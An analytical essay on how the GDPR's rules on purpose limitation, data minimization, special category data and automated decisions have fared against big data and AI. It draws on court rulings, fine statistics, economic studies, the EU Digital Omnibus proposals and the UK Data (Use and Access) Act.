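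A company may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses special category data, the company cannot rely on a contract and needs either explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

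This last rule connects the two articles. If the shop's purchase records reveal that a customer has diabetes, the shop can't justify automated scoring by arguing that handling loan contracts requires it. After *Meta*, this is true even if nobody was looking for diabetes.

The GDPR also requires controllers to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of a particular decision, and recitals are not binding, so scholars argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

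### What human review costs, and what it protects

Zarsky warned that the GDPR could make big data analysis "suboptimal and inefficient". Human review under Article 22 would make the shop's lending less efficient. If the shop receives 50,000 loan applications a year and an employee spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take more than 8,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs. Article 22 could also make decisions less accurate, because a reviewer may overrule a correct prediction, and a company that has to explain its decisions may choose a simpler model that predicts less well. *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* (2018) is more cautious about accuracy and describes algorithmic decisions as faster but only "arguably" more accurate.

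The shop loses much less efficiency if it can use one of the exceptions, because it then has to provide human review only for applicants who ask for it. If 2% ask, the work falls to about 170 hours a year. Article 22 is burdensome mainly for companies that cannot use an exception, or that involve a person in every decision so that the article doesn't apply.

Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, defend the rules by tracing them to constitutional values such as autonomy and legal certainty, and hold that human dignity should outrank technology and economic efficiency. On this view, an applicant is entitled to have a person consider her case even if a computer would decide it just as well. This will not persuade someone who cares only about correct results, but EU law protects dignity as a fundamental right, so the argument has legal weight there that it might lack elsewhere.

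The argument from error should appeal even to people who care only about results. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about an applicant who bought test strips for her father. She can explain to a reviewer that the strips were for him, but the model has no field for that information.

Discrimination is also a serious danger, but Article 22 is a weak remedy for it. ITU notes that lenders often have fewer records of groups that borrowed less in the past, so they may judge members of those groups less accurately. It also describes a patent Facebook secured in 2015 for filtering loan applications by the average credit rating of an applicant's friends. Someone reviewing a single file is unlikely to notice either problem, because both show up only across many applicants. Völkerrechtsblog likewise concludes that the GDPR can help individuals but does little against discrimination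 between groups.

Article 9, like data minimization, can make discrimination harder to detect. To find out whether its model treats ethnic minorities unfairly, the shop would need to know which applicants belong to them. *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* argues that the GDPR prohibits this use of special category data in many circumstances. Here the incompatibility Zarsky describes harms the people Article 9 should protect, which is a better reason to change the law than the cost of employing reviewers.

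### Credit scores and explanations

For several years Article 22 seemed likely to become irrelevant in the way Zarsky predicted, because a company could avoid it by splitting a decision in two. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, made this harder. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details and weightings secret, and it argued that only the lenders made decisions.

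The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

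*SCHUFA* weakens the prediction of irrelevance and, for the same reason, supports the prediction of higher costs. A credit agency now needs either an exception for its scores or customers who treat them as one factor among several. It is still unclear how much reliance counts as "strong", and a lender that wants to avoid the rule has an incentive to record other factors even if they don't change the outcome.

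*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, settled much of the dispute about explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude access to such information as a general rule.

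This weakens the argument that models must be less accurate if their decisions are to be explained. The shop could keep a model that nobody can follow step by step, run it again with altered data, and tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had missed one payment instead of three. Testing a model this way is a burden, but a far smaller one than replacing it with a worse model.

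The ruling gives applicants less help when the reason for a refusal is a bad one. If the shop tells someone that she would have qualified without the foot cream, she knows why it refused her but may still be unable to overturn the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt foresaw this in 2019, pointing to *Nowak* (C-434/16), in which the Court treated an exam candidate's script as personal data but did not let him use data protection law to correct his answers or challenge the marking. They concluded that the right to contest would probably succeed only where the input data were wrong or the controller had broken some other rule, such as a law against discrimination. The applicant could object that the foot cream was never hers, or that the shop had used health data without her consent, but Article 22 would not let her object merely that foot cream is a poor reason to refuse a loan.

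## Was the GDPR ignored, did it hold Europe back, or was it reinterpreted?

Zarsky left open how the GDPR would fail. Either its provisions would soon become irrelevant, or companies would obey them and European innovation would stall. Both predictions could come true across a whole economy, if the largest platforms treat fines as a running cost while small lenders delete their old records. They can't both be true of one company and one rule, since a rule the company ignores can't slow its research. The GDPR could also avoid both outcomes if regulators and courts read the rules loosely or lawmakers rewrite them.

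### Fines and compliance

By January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper had counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since May 2018. More than half came from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Fines have grown far beyond the €150,000 that Facebook was fined in 2017, before the GDPR took effect. But the €7.1 billion total is only about a twentieth of the 2024 revenue of Meta, Facebook's owner.

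Much of the total in fines has little to do with big data. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok's €530 million fine in 2025 was mainly for transfers to China. The Irish authority's 2024 fine against LinkedIn was closer to Zarsky's subject. LinkedIn was fined €310 million for analyzing its members' behavior for targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. In 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org also reported, in its running coverage *Digitaler Omnibus*, a record fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from the gay dating app Grindr.

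The privacy group noyb, which Max Schrems chairs, calculated that data protection authorities imposed fines in about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023. In its survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, 74% thought an inspector would find relevant violations at an average company. noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and the cases it counted include complaints that had no merit or that led to an order instead of a fine. The survey is harder to dismiss, because many respondents work for the companies in question.

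Clearview AI is the clearest case of a company ignoring the law. The American firm copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct. Clearview has no office in the EU, so the fines are hard to collect.

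This only partly supports Zarsky's prediction that the provisions would lose their relevance because they didn't fit the technology. Clearview could ignore them because nobody could make it pay its fines, and companies had neglected the 1995 Directive for much the same reason. Counting fines can't distinguish rules that are impossible to follow from rules that companies can break at little cost.

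### What the economists measured

In 2015 Zarsky suggested studying what happens when a country changes its privacy law. Several groups of economists have since done this with the GDPR. They usually compare the change among European firms after May 2018 with the change among similar American firms over the same period, so that anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

Mert Demirer and three co-authors applied this method to seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computation than expected from the comparison with American firms. If a typical American firm's storage had grown from 100 to 200 terabytes, a comparable European firm's would have grown to about 148. The economists estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Silicon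 Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, cites the storage and computation figures to argue that the law undermines innovation.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that companies ignored the GDPR, since a company that ignored it would have had no reason to shrink its databases. They are weaker evidence of harm, because data minimization is supposed to make companies store less, and the provider's records show how much data firms held but not how valuable it was. Some of the missing 26% might have led to discoveries, but some may have been of little use, such as ten-year-old delivery addresses.

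Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. They argue that although most apps fail, nobody can tell at launch which will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some of the successes. The same reasoning makes open-ended data analysis attractive. The study's comparison is weak because developers sell apps worldwide, which leaves no obvious group unaffected by the GDPR. Other changes in the app market around May 2018 could also explain part of the fall.

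Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital investment in young companies. According to Silicon Continent, European deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. But this figure describes the short run, when investors may have been waiting to see how authorities would apply the law. It also overstates Europe's loss if investors moved deals to America, because moving one deal from Berlin to Boston widens the gap between the continents by two.

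A critical review of this literature by Martin and von Grafenstein concludes that economists have studied the subject surprisingly little and that some of the better-known papers have significant flaws. They still judge that, on balance, the GDPR is having a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, alongside some positive effects. Because they are willing to criticize the studies, their conclusion is probably the best support for this part of Zarsky's prediction.

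Evidence about AI is more limited. Silicon Continent argues that the GDPR has hindered European AI by making it more expensive to store and process training data. This is a reasonable inference from the cloud figures, but those figures don't measure AI. Individual products have also been delayed. Meta, for example, postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, after the Irish authority asked it not to train on Europeans' posts, and didn't launch a limited version until March 2025.

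None of these economists measured privacy, so they can't test Zarsky's claim that Europeans might lose innovation without gaining protection. Smaller databases leave less for a hacker to steal, but studies of cloud storage, app launches or investment can't establish whether people also suffered fewer leaks or unfair decisions.

### Bending the rules

Some scholars thought the GDPR was more adaptable than Zarsky did. Pagallo (2017), in *The Legal Challenges of Big Data*, looked for flexibility in "secondary rules", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for rules about making, changing and applying other rules. For example, if a primary rule bans keeping data longer than necessary, a secondary rule can let regulators issue guidance on how long is necessary, so the law can adjust without a new vote in Parliament.

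Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia made the fullest case for flexible reading in the 2020 STOA study for the European Parliament. They concluded that the GDPR needed no major change to accommodate AI, although controllers badly needed guidance on its vague terms. They read data minimization as allowing a controller to add personal data if the benefit for its purpose outweighs the extra risk to the people concerned. The controller can also reduce that risk by making the data harder to connect to individuals, without necessarily collecting less. This reading would help the shop that mines its purchase records, at least while its analyst is looking for patterns. It would also replace a limit on quantity with a weighing of risks and benefits, which the shop would initially do itself.

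In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the request of the Irish authority. The Board accepted that a developer may rely on legitimate interests to train a model if it has a lawful and specific interest, needs the personal data to pursue it, and shows that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The last condition depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and on safeguards such as a chance to object.

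The Board said that a trained model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract training data about individuals from it or obtain such data by querying it. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then truly anonymizes it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation. This is a considerable concession, because the authority can still punish the training, but the developer may be able to keep using the model.

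The opinion only partly answers Zarsky. The Board expressly left aside compatible purposes, special categories and automated decisions, so it dealt with just one of his four concepts, data minimization, and only as part of the test for legitimate interests.

A German court soon considered one of the omitted subjects. From 27 May 2025, Meta planned to train AI on posts that adult users of Facebook and Instagram had made public. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive means would work as well, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private.

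Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data was the difficult part, because public posts are full of remarks about health, religion and sex. The Cologne court reasoned that people who publish such facts about themselves fall under the exception for data they have "manifestly made public". That exception doesn't cover someone whose friend posts about her illness. In such cases, the court held that the ban takes effect only once the person asks for her data to be removed. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under Article 9. The Cologne judges thought AI training was different because Meta was not seeking information about any particular person. They decided in summary proceedings and did not refer the question to the Court of Justice, which could still disagree.

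Flexible readings of the GDPR have therefore helped companies much more in building models than in making decisions about people. A language model's developer can plausibly say that it has no interest in any individual whose words it uses, but a lender is interested in the individual applicant. The Court of Justice has read the GDPR more strictly over time on credit scores and inferred health data.

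### Rewriting the law

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package grew out of the EU's concern with competitiveness after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the subject, and the Commission expected it to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package would affect some of Zarsky's four rules much more than others.

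For purpose limitation, the Commission wanted to confirm that controllers may reuse data for research and statistics without weighing the Article 6(4) factors. It also proposed a definition of scientific research that could include work with a commercial aim, which would remove some of the doubt about whether product development inside companies counts. The proposal would leave data minimization unchanged, and its new Article 88c, which confirms that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, lists minimization among the safeguards.

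A proposed exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remain in an AI training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to delete any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent them from influencing the system's output. A change to Article 22 would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. A shop that offers loans could then refuse them automatically without having to argue that its employees were unable to read the applications.

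The most far-reaching change was to the definition of personal data, on which all four rules depend. Information would no longer be personal for an organization that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. If the shop replaced its customers' names with codes and sent the purchase records to an outside analyst who had no means of identifying the customers, the GDPR would not apply to the analyst. Rijo says this codifies a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

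The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, first rejected much of this and then restored some of it. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the changes to personal data, scientific research and Article 22 from an early Council text. In April the Council also opposed Article 88c in a second draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 would let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, with a right to object, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. It keeps the present definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the position again includes a definition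 of scientific research and attaches more safeguards to the exception for sensitive data in AI.

Sources disagree about how much the AI rule would change. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* notes that data protection authorities already accept legitimate interests as a basis for AI, but argues that investors will hesitate until this is written into the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from a law and economics blog, likewise recommends both Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argues against a special rule because it could create a presumption in favor of large-scale reuse, whereas companies now have to justify each case. Both sides can be right, because investors would get their certainty largely from companies no longer expecting to lose when challenged. Zarsky pointed out in 2015 that a clear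 prohibition would provide just as much certainty.

Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, blames a massive lobbying campaign by large technology companies, with support from Germany and Ireland. Yet Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. Rudl reports that the German government had wanted the Commission to assess the effects beforehand and was unhappy with the plans for cookies, so its vote was not simply a vote for privacy. Industry also complains that reform is too slow, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

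As of December 2026, none of the proposed changes to the GDPR has become law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scores these amendments by whether they would strengthen or weaken protection. By this measure, the center-right European People's Party most favors loosening the rules, while the Socialists, the Greens and the Left have clearly positive scores. The scoring is noyb's own, but it suggests that the result will depend on the parties in between.

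A companion proposal on AI moved faster and became law in July 2026. Rijo explains that it postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Lenders that automate their decisions thus gained 16 months before those duties apply to them, though Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025. The Act's main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026.

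The biggest change is to automated decisions. A British company may now make them on almost any legal basis, including ordinary legitimate interests, if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps the EU's stricter approach for decisions that use special category data. A British version of the shop could therefore refuse loans automatically without getting consent or showing that automation was necessary for a contract, but the stricter rules would apply if the purchase records it used revealed who had diabetes. The Commission's proposal for Article 22 is more modest, since it only makes the existing exception for contracts easier to use.

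The Act makes more cautious changes to purpose limitation. It lists some new uses of data that always count as compatible with the original purpose, but these concern matters such as crime, emergencies and tax, so they do little for a company looking for patterns in its sales. Commercial research benefits more, because the Act covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whoever pays for it. Both the Act and the Commission's plan keep data minimization.

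In December 2025 the Commission renewed the decision that lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain, after finding that British law still offers essentially equivalent protection. It assessed British law as a whole and did not endorse each change, but the finding makes it harder for the Commission to argue that Europeans would be unsafe without Article 22 in its present form.
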